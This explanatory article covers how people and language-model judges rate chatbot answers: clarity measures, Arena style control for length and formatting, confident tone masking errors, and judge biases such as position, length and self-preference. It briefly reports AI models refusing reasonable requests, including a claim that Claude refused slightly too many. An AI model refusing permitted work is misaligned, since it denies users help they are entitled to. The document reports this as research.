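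By this measure A is far easier, and its score of 117 is above the 100 usually given as the top of the scale. But someone who has never opened a tap will learn much more from B. "Stem", "seat" and "dress" have one syllable each, but they are plumbers' terms (to dress a seat is to grind it smooth). The formula also ignores the order of the sentences. If A told the reader to pull the stem before shutting the stop tap, which would flood the kitchen, it would still score 117.

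Researchers at Google ran into this problem when they built a tool for simplifying difficult texts. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) report that changes in the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a related formula based on the same two averages, had only a limited correlation with people's ratings of how easy the texts were. They replaced the formula with a language model's ratings, adjusted to match people's ratings.

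### How much clarity counts in a vote

The chip company Nvidia has published several sets of answers that people rated on more than one quality. One of these, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 annotators in the United States. At least three of them scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After the researchers removed about half of the annotations as unreliable, 21,362 rated answers remained. The table shows how strongly each quality correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in the first HelpSteer dataset, where a single person rated each answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

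| Correlation with judged helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Coherence is the rating closest to a measure of clarity. Under the instructions, which label it "Coherence/Clarity", raters judge whether a person can follow the answer, but also whether it contradicts itself, repeats itself or changes style. In HelpSteer2, coherence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in helpfulness (0.50² = 0.25), and correctness for almost nine tenths.

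This probably understates how much clarity matters. The average answer scored 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. Nearly every answer was coherent, so coherence can't explain much of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the fall from 0.63 to newer models rarely writing anything incoherent. The figure for correctness, however, looks too high. That score also covered whether the answer did everything the prompt asked for, and raters who like an answer may score it higher on every scale.

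Raters also agreed less about coherence than about helpfulness. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness. This is partly because scores bunch near the top, but clarity may also be more personal. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) left "ease of understanding" off the list of errors for annotators to mark because they considered it too subjective.

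These are ratings of single answers, but they track votes closely. The annotators for HelpSteer2 also said which of the two answers to each prompt they preferred, and by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.90 between these preferences and the difference in helpfulness scores. Some of that correlation is surely due to annotators staying consistent with the scores they had given both answers just before choosing. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

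### Separating clarity from everything else

Clear answers also tend to be relevant, well organised and free of bad mistakes, so a simple correlation can't isolate the effect of clarity. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate it using about 5,200 single-question contests from Arena's early data in which the visitor had picked a winner. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, scored both answers from 0 to 3 on properties such as "clear", "friendly" and "well formatted". It also listed their errors and classified them as minor, moderate or severe. The researchers measured length by counting words, which brought the total to 29 properties.

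In one of these contests, a visitor wanted a plan for an afternoon and evening in Paris, with no museums and preferably vegan food. Answer A was 102 words long and scored 3 for "clear". Answer B was 346 words long, scored 2 and sent the visitor to a museum. For each property, Li and colleagues recorded +1 if A did better, −1 if B did and 0 if they were equal. So A got +1 for clarity and +1 for having fewer severe errors, but −1 for length and −1 for richness of information. The visitor chose A. One contest can't show which of these differences mattered, but thousands can, because the properties line up differently each time. The researchers fitted a weight $\alpha_i$ to each property so that the formula

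$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{29}\phi_{29})}}$$

predicted the votes as well as possible, where $\phi_i$ is the +1, 0 or −1 for property $i$. If two answers differ on only one property, the formula gives the chance that the better one on that property wins. Li and colleagues did this for Arena's visitors and then for 32 language models, which had judged the same pairs.

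| Chance of winning for an answer with fewer errors, all else equal | Arena visitors | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Visitors preferred answers with fewer severe errors, but much less strongly than GPT-4-Turbo did, and they were nearly indifferent to smaller errors. They also seemed to care less than GPT-4-Turbo about clarity. The researchers ranked the properties separately for 16 groups of requests, such as creative writing or requests containing a mistake. Clarity was among the three properties GPT-4-Turbo most preferred in four groups, including advice and factual questions, but it was never among the visitors' top three. When visitors asked for advice, they most favoured answers that were long, well formatted and rich in information.

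This comparison is biased towards GPT-4-Turbo because the same model judged which answers were clear and which contained errors, and then voted on them. If a visitor disagreed with GPT-4-Turbo about whether an answer was clear, the visitor's vote would seem to ignore clarity. The fitted formulas predicted GPT-4-Turbo's choices better than the visitors' (87% against 78%), as one would expect if the properties described its own view of the answers. Four of the researchers checked a sample of 100 of GPT-4-Turbo's clarity scores and agreed with 93, which is some reassurance, but they were also outsiders to the conversations. GPT-4-Turbo scored clarity without seeing the question, so it couldn't take into account what the visitor wanted to know. The average answer scored 2.54 out of 3 for clarity, which leaves little room for clarity to decide a vote. The finding that people are fairly tolerant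 of errors is more convincing, since the gap for severe errors is so large. All the models involved date from 2023 or earlier, so these results don't show what current models prefer.

There is little sign that people prefer answers written in plain language. In HelpSteer2, answers with more sophisticated language scored slightly higher for helpfulness. Hosking and colleagues tested this more directly by telling models to write either with short words, as if to a child, or with long words and technical terms, as if they were experts. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers and another rated their complexity. The correlation between quality and complexity was 0.53, so complex answers generally got better marks. They may have deserved them, because the researchers' own check found fewer factual errors in the complex answers. Complex answers also sounded more confident, which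 could have raised their marks without making them any clearer. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides that the raters hadn't asked for, so the raters didn't need to understand the answers for their own purposes.

### What readers can answer afterwards

Guidroz and colleagues tested comprehension directly, with 4,563 adults who used English as a first or main language. They chose 31 passages from medical papers, biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computer science. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, rewrote each passage in simpler language while trying to keep all the information. The researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions on each passage before seeing the simplified versions, so the questions couldn't favour the simplified wording. They randomly showed participants the original, the simplified version or both, and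 let only some of them look back at the text while answering.

Among people who could look back at the passages, those with the original versions got 44.3% of the questions right and those with the simplified versions got 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 6.3). People who had to answer from memory did worse with both versions, but simplification helped them about as much. The gain was largest for medical papers, at 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science and 3.5 for law.

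Each question had five options, so someone guessing at random would get about 20% right. If people know a share $k$ of the answers and guess the rest at random, their expected score is $k + 0.2(1 - k)$. By that calculation, readers of the originals knew about 30% of the answers and readers of the simplified passages about 35%. Simplifying the text clearly helped, but readers still didn't know most of the answers.

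Simplification also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.24 and their ratings of how easy the questions were by 0.33, on scales from −2 to 2. So on average, people who found the text easier had also understood more of it, which supports using people's judgments of clarity. But the paper also reports significant gains in confidence for biology and for literature and philosophy, the two subjects for which it lists no gain in correct answers. Readers of those passages apparently felt surer without learning much more.

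Longer explanations can have the same effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people a model's answers to 40 questions each, on school and professional subjects or on trivia. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People estimated the probability that each answer was right.

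Participants believed an answer more when its explanation was longer. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations differ in their effect on confidence than if they do not. For short explanations compared with none, the factor was over 100.

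Long explanations made people more confident but did not seem to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor (0.23) was moderate evidence of no real difference. These scores are low partly because the experiment put "I am sure" in front of wrong answers as well as right ones. But in a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, people still scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

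This experiment measured participants' trust in an answer rather than their understanding of it. Most participants knew little about the topics, so even a perfectly clear explanation might not have let them spot a mistake. The experiment does show that people treat an explanation as evidence partly because an explanation is present.

### Why smooth text can feel understood

One explanation in that experiment shows how this can happen. The question was what a moving 1.5 kg cart and a stationary 0.5 kg cart have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but its short, confident explanation, that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions", was wrong. The conserved quantity is momentum, which is mass times velocity, and the carts share a velocity only because they are stuck together.

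A reader who hasn't studied physics would probably find nothing odd about this sentence. It is short and grammatical, and it leads to the right answer. People mostly notice that they haven't understood something when they get stuck, and nothing here stops them. The misunderstanding shows only if somebody asks a further question, such as how fast the carts move after the collision. A reader who believed the explanation would say that they move at the first cart's original speed. But the same momentum is now shared by 2 kg instead of 1.5 kg, so they move at 1.5 / 2 = 75% of that speed. Voters never have to answer such a question, so their votes can show only that the text was easy to read.

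Prior knowledge might protect people from this, but believing they have it doesn't seem to. Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% were barely better than other participants at judging GPT-3.5's answers (0.600 against 0.579), and there was no good evidence that the difference was real.

Clarity also depends on what the reader already knows. A plumber would find Answer A about the tap clear and might be irritated by B, which never mentions the seat. With medical advice, a patient may need the words "blood thinner", while a pharmacist needs the name of the drug, because different blood thinners interact with different medicines. Guidroz and colleagues found that simplification tended to help most on questions that few readers of the original had got right, which suggests that it most helps people who struggle with the material. Their study didn't test whether it helps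 experts, because they excluded anyone who had studied the subject. A correlation across all readers can therefore be misleading. The weak link between complexity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 might mean that language level hardly matters, or that some prompts need plain words and others need technical ones, and the two effects cancel out.

### The missing link between votes and comprehension

None of these studies asked people to choose between two answers and then tested what they had understood. The HelpSteer datasets and Li and colleagues connect votes to judged clarity, and Guidroz and colleagues connect a reader's sense of ease to comprehension. It is tempting to join the two and conclude that votes track comprehension, but correlations don't chain together like that. If votes have a correlation of $r_1$ with judged clarity, and judged clarity has a correlation of $r_2$ with comprehension,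 the correlation between votes and comprehension can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

If the first correlation is 0.50, as in HelpSteer2, and the second is also 0.50, the correlation between votes and comprehension could be anywhere from −0.50 to 1.00. Votes could follow comprehension perfectly, or people could tend to prefer the answers they understand less well. My guess is that the link is moderate and positive, because nothing above suggests that people dislike understanding things.

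A third of the groups in Guidroz and colleagues' experiment saw the original and the simplified passage together, so the researchers could have filled this gap with one more question, asking those people which version they preferred. They could then have checked whether the simplified versions that won the most votes were also the ones other readers had learned the most from.

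## How much do length, formatting and confident wording sway voters?

Headings, bold text and a confident tone can make an answer look clear before anyone has read it properly. The person with the dripping tap may have picked the six steps because they were useful, because the bold headings made them easy to find, or because the longer answer looked more thorough. Researchers can't tell which from one vote, but with many thousands they can measure how often the longer or more heavily formatted answer wins, then recalculate the ranking as if all the answers had matched in length and formatting.

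### How style control works

Arena calls this recalculation style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it on the site, which the LMSYS research group then ran. The method comes from earlier work on correcting model judges for their preference for long answers. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts each vote from the scores of the two models alone. Style control adds a term for every measured difference between the two answers:

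$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots]}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, and one unit of $\beta$ equals about 174 Arena points. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or number of headings, and its coefficient $\gamma$ is the weight on that feature. Fitting all the scores and coefficients together gives the style-controlled scores, which are the fitted $\beta$s.

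LMSYS counted length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and divided the difference by the total:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

On this measure, the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is much larger than the difference between 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled each feature by its standard deviation to put length and headings on a common scale. The standard deviation is roughly the typical size of the difference.

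Suppose the answer with six steps has 300 tokens and the short one has 100. The relative difference is (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5. If the standard deviation were 0.25 (an invented figure), $z$ would be 2. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so length adds 2 × 0.249 ≈ 0.5 to the sum in the square brackets. If the two models have equal scores and we ignore the headings, the longer answer has a 62% chance of winning. In an ordinary ranking, a 62% win rate would put its model about 87 points ahead. Style control attributes that lead to length, so the two models get the same score.

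Researchers can estimate $\gamma$ because answers by the same model vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, its overall quality can't be the reason, since that is the same in every contest. But the reason could be something about those answers other than their length.

### What it did to the rankings

LMSYS developed style control after a puzzling result in the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Arena while Claude models ranked lower than many users expected from their own experience. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* offers two explanations based on a reading of the contests: GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests, which is not a matter of formatting.

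When LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting together, length had the largest coefficient (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). In an otherwise even contest, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win 50.5% of the time. But longer answers also tend to contain more formatting, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from each. When LMSYS adjusted for formatting alone, the coefficient for lists more than tripled to 0.111.

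| Rank on Arena, August 2024 | Original | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader kept its place, but the two small models fell and the Claude models rose. The changes in rank depended on which features LMSYS adjusted for. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when the adjustment covered only length and eight when it covered only formatting.

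Arena has since made style control routine. In its *FAQ*, Arena says it uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because features such as style control are easy to add, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public. In August 2025 Arena set its ranking of search assistants to the ordinary model, without style control, because style affected those votes differently. This implies that its chat rankings use style control by default, so the scores on its text leaderboard are probably style-controlled.

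LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the list of features to include the number of emoji and a five-step scale of tone, from very negative to very positive. Arena added them because newer models had become more emotionally expressive, but acknowledged that a positive tone might simply go along with better answers.

The data company Scale AI found similar preferences on a site where people compare models during ordinary chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The rest were presumably ties. These figures are unadjusted, so part of the gap may exist because better models also write more.

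Scale AI fitted a model with style features and found that users favoured longer answers, richer formatting and, more surprisingly, answers that took longer to load. Its researchers suggest that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but accept that something unmeasured may explain the pattern. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when they adjusted for formatting alone, and went back to ninth when they also adjusted for length and loading time.

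### What wins votes in French

Zilinskas and colleagues looked at many more features in their study of Compar:IA, the French voting site where Zilinskas works. They ranked 116 models using 137,293 votes on French conversations where the visitor had picked a winner. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the visitor could see at the time, leaving out anything the models wrote later.

Besides length and five kinds of formatting, they measured readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. To measure variety, they slid a 50-token window along each answer, divided the number of different words in each window by the total number in it, and averaged the results. A text that keeps repeating "tap" scores lower than one that also mentions the handle, the washer and the valve. They used a fixed window because words repeat more as a text gets longer, so the same ratio over a whole answer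 would penalise long answers.

The researchers had every measurement for 127,092 votes and fitted all the features in one model. They report changes in odds, which are wins divided by losses. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds mean 111 wins for every 100 losses, or a win rate of 52.6%.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds of winning | Win rate in an otherwise even contest |
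|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists (not statistically significant) | +1.7% | 50.4% |

None of these changes has a large effect on its own. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all of vocabulary variety, bold text and length would win about 58% of otherwise even contests.

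Readability had little association with votes. Neither the French reading-ease formula nor the Flesch–Kincaid grade level was significantly linked to them. A third formula, Coleman–Liau, showed an association of +3.4%, but Zilinskas and colleagues give it little weight because the three formulas overlap heavily and two were calibrated for English. This fits the earlier evidence that voters don't particularly favour plain language.

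The estimates depend heavily on which other features are in the formula. Bold text went with 27.0% higher odds when it was the only feature, 19.0% alongside the other kinds of formatting, and 11.0% after the researchers added length and language. The estimates also depend on whether the formula includes the models' scores. Without them, the figures for bold text and vocabulary variety would have been 29.1% and 32.3%, because the models that people prefer also tend to use more bold text and a more varied vocabulary.

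Length was the dominant feature on Arena in 2024 but ranked behind bold text on Compar:IA. One reason may be that extra length helps less when answers are already long, because the added text is less likely to contain something the reader needs. Each additional standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, compared with 6.3% among longer ones, and half of the Compar:IA answers had more than about 690 tokens. The coefficients also aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS used the relative difference in length while Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference in tokens.

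Vocabulary variety arguably reflects content as well as style. An answer that names the spindle, the washer and the stop tap is more varied in vocabulary, and also more specific, than one that calls everything "the part". When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words, as a rough way to exclude names, the association fell only to 13.3%. It fell to 11.7% when they left out common function words such as "the" and "of". Neither test removed ordinary technical terms, so voters may have been rewarding detail.

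### Does the adjusted ranking measure ability better?

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live site had a different mix of votes. Turning on style control there in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

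Many models have nearly equal scores, so a small change can move a model past dozens of others. This makes these jumps look more dramatic than they are. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting changed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of contests.

The adjusted ranking needs independent evidence, even though many people would find a ranking led by GPT-5.3 more plausible. If style control removes a bias and leaves the models' abilities, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't use votes. The researchers compared the adjusted ranking with seven such benchmarks. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests.

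| Rank correlation with | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. Each of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that moved furthest on the live site, because the researchers couldn't match them to the index. A model can also do well on hard science questions without being much help with a household repair.

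Still, this result is evidence against the idea that style control simply reveals ability. One possible reason is that more capable models also write fuller and better organised answers, so adjusting for style removes part of their real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which seems right because only the raw ranking predicts which answers people will choose when the models write in their usual style.

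### Confident wording and missed errors

Counts of bold text and tokens don't measure tone. Hosking and colleagues studied it in 2023 as part of a wider test of which faults lower people's opinion of an answer. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then calculated how far each kind of error lowered the rating.

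Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, made no measurable difference, but hardly any answers contained them.

The low weight for factual errors may be partly a measurement problem. Crowdworkers agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable labels make any link look weaker. Their general impression of an answer also affected their ratings. When the researchers substituted an answer to a different question, crowdworkers rated it as less factual, even though being off-topic doesn't make an answer's claims false.

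To test the effect of tone directly, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers who couldn't see this instruction marked errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers. The table leaves out refusals.

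| Answers marked as containing a factual error | By crowdworkers | By the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer errors while the researchers found more. Crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at only about a tenth of it in assertive ones.

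The researchers seem to have checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their figures could be off by about ten points, and the apparent rise in real errors might be chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis. But neither problem easily explains the wide gap between the two groups on assertive answers, which suggests that a firm tone stops people from looking for mistakes.

The effect of tone on overall ratings is less certain. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but telling a model to be cautious also changed what it said. When one model was told to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. When told to be assertive, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. A reader who wanted sloe gin had good reason to prefer the recipe, whatever they thought of the tone.

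All the models in this experiment, including Falcon 40B, MPT-30B and Llama 2 13B, date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make different and probably fewer mistakes, so the percentages won't apply to them. But readers' tendency to trust a confident speaker is less likely to have changed. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and also reported a worrying bias in how they rated factual errors.

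### Distraction or help?

Length and formatting may affect votes by distracting people from the substance of an answer, in which case a ranking should correct for them. Or they may affect votes because they make the answer better, since a longer answer can be more complete and headings make it easier to find the right step during a repair.

Style control can't show whether longer answers win because they are more useful or because length itself sways voters, however many votes go into it. Suppose longer answers win 60% of the time on two websites that collect votes on repair advice. On the first, they win because they more often remind people to turn the water off. On the second, they win only because people assume that more text means more expertise. The regression uses the lengths and the votes, which are the same on both sites, so it gives both the same length coefficient. Adjusting for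 length would then remove useful information on the first site and a bias on the second. LMSYS made a similar point about reasoning questions, where an answer that shows its working is both longer and more likely to be right.

Some evidence suggests that formatting really does help. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they learned. Those people were studying course material rather than choosing between answers. But the Compar:IA votes also show that people don't reward formatting everywhere. Code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds in coding requests, where they make code easier to copy, and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks, where they have little use. (The researchers sorted requests by keywords and hadn't validated the method, so these figures are rough.)

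Other evidence better fits the idea that formatting distracts voters. When people voted after a single exchange, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning. When they voted after a longer conversation, it was associated with only 3.1% higher odds, while the figure for vocabulary variety hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Perhaps people rely on appearance when they have little else to go on. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different needs or harder questions, which could also explain the difference.

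In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted long explanations more, which is also hard to defend as good judgement because those explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Users of Planorama, however, preferred plans with fewer steps, so length doesn't always attract people.

The case that voters are biased is strongest for confident wording, where people missed errors. It is much weaker for headings and bold text, which could plausibly help readers. A preference for longer answers could reflect bias or good judgment, depending on what the extra words contain.

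### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could settle much of this by changing how an answer is presented while keeping its content the same. This is easy to do for formatting. They could take one set of instructions for the tap, present it once with headings and bold text and once in plain paragraphs, and ask people to vote between the two. Since the words are identical, any preference must come from the formatting.

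Such a test would need only about 2,900 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 52.6%. The Compar:IA estimate implies a rise of that size for a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text.

The votes would show whether formatting sways people, but not whether it helps them. Testing that would require a second group to use the answers, with each person given one version at random. If people fixed the tap faster or made fewer mistakes with the formatted version, the voters were right to prefer it.

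Length is harder to test because any added words are either information or padding. Researchers would need at least two longer versions, one with extra useful detail and one that repeats what the short version already covers. If voters preferred both to the short version by the same margin, they would be responding to length itself. Testing tone needs similar care, because a rewritten answer must keep the same facts and instructions.

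Several experiments have used part of this design. Guidroz and colleagues changed the wording of passages but collected no preferences, and Steyvers and colleagues varied length but measured trust instead of votes. Hosking and colleagues varied tone and collected ratings, but the content changed as well. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting on Arena, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

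## Are model judges a better guide than human voters?

Experiments on presentation take thousands of votes, and collecting them from people is slow and costs money. So researchers often use a model judge, a language model that votes in place of a person. A model doesn't get bored during a long answer, and it may catch a factual error that a hurried voter would miss. But researchers mostly check these judges by measuring how well they match human votes, which can't show whether a judge is better than the voters.

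### How a model judge works

The quickest way to make a model judge is to prompt a general-purpose model with the user's request, the two answers and an instruction to reply "A", "B" or "tie". The other way is to train a reward model on past votes, as Anthropic did, and choose the answer it scores higher. A prompted judge's standards come from its general training and the wording of the prompt, while a reward model's come from the voters.

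Model judges and human voters are both usually checked against human votes, because most requests have no answer key. Suppose voters picked the more helpful answer in 60 out of 100 pairs. A judge that always agreed with them would make the same 40 mistakes. A judge that agreed with them on 70 pairs could be right on anywhere from 30 to 90. It would be right on 90 if the voters were wrong about all 30 pairs where the two differed, and on 30 if the voters were right about all of them.

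In practice, agreement between model judges and human annotators is often modest. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Human annotators had spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checking facts where necessary, and had chosen A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of these labels, while always giving the most common label would have matched 66.0%. That baseline is high partly because people called 94.6% of the pairs a tie on safety. On a measure that gives A, B and ties equal weight, the judge scored 49 out of 100 and the most common label scored 28, so the judge did detect real differences.

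Two popular ways to improve model judges helped little. A majority vote of the five best judges did no better than the best one alone, and asking judges to explain themselves before deciding didn't consistently make them agree with people more often. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges could write reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with them, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

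Model judges can also greatly exaggerate a slight human preference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers preferred stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before answering, 55.2% of the time. A model judge preferred them in 59 of 60 pairs. On the Arena scale, these results correspond to leads of about 36 and 700 points. Both favored the reasoning models, but anyone relying on the judge would greatly overestimate how strongly readers preferred them.

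### Position

A prompted judge reads both answers as one stretch of text, so swapping their order can change the verdict. In the PRIMEAPE tests, judges chose whichever answer came first, in both orders, in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%, so about one verdict in five depended on position. Position also affects people, as the preference for the left side of the screen on Arena shows.

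The standard correction is to judge every pair twice. Take the two answers about the dripping tap, with the six steps as A and the short answer as B:

1. The judge sees A first and picks A.
2. The judge sees B first and picks B.
3. The verdicts conflict, so the result counts as a tie.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this rule and records a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. The rule is sensible, but it can hide a real preference. Suppose the judge gives the six steps one more point than the short answer for content, and adds two points to whichever answer comes first. The six steps win 3–0 when they come first and lose 2–1 when they come second. Calling this a tie removes the effect of position, but it also removes the judge's one-point preference for the six steps.

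*Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows how large the problem can get. After a swap, judges from four model families changed their choice of answer on 42.1% (Qwen), 47.3% (Llama), 53.4% (Yi) and 78.8% (Gemma) of pairs. Ordinary indecision can't explain the two highest figures. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order, it will change its choice with probability

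$$2p(1-p)$$

This can't exceed 50%, the value for a judge that picks at random. But a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$ will change its choice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A $q$ of 0.88 gives 79%, which matches Gemma's rate. Under the tie rule, Gemma would pick a winner in only about a fifth of the pairs.

### Length

Judges also tend to favour longer answers. They may partly have learned this from people, since many general-purpose models were trained on human preferences. Judges in the PRIMEAPE tests chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the human annotators. If the annotators are the standard, only the 4.7-point difference counts as bias. But if people also give length too much weight, a judge that matches them will still be biased.

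A more direct test is to rewrite one answer and check whether the verdict changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports on a preprint by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University who tested GPT-4o, now an old model, this way. Changing an answer's length reversed the model's verdict in 36.6% of tests, and turning an answer into a comprehensive list did so in 39.4%. The researchers drew on cases where people had unanimously disagreed with a model's judgement, so the rates may be lower on ordinary pairs. Their statistical correction undid about 32% of the shifts caused by bias.

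Dubois and colleagues published the best-known correction for length in 2024. They applied it to AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test in which a GPT-4 judge compared each model's answers with those of a reference model. They fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with a term for the difference in length, then calculated how often each AI model would have won if the answers had been the same length. Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes, and neither method separates padding from useful detail.

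### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model used as a judge may have to assess its own answers. Experiments in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggest one way this can bias the result. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from that of other writers better than chance, and the more extra training improved this ability, the more strongly the models favoured their own text.

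Estimates of how much model judges favor their own answers vary. Mikhailov and colleagues paired judges with answers from their own model family and found self-preference in nine of twelve pairings, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. Arena reported in September 2026 that judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose those same responses. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, a 70% relative increase would mean the model chose them 68% of the time, while an 11-point increase would mean 51%.

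Some of this preference may be deserved, since a strong model often writes the better answer and choosing the better answer isn't bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier work relied mainly on subjective tasks, where it is hard to tell whether the preference is deserved. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make a similar criticism and use human ratings to separate quality from bias. That works only to the extent that the human ratings measure quality well.

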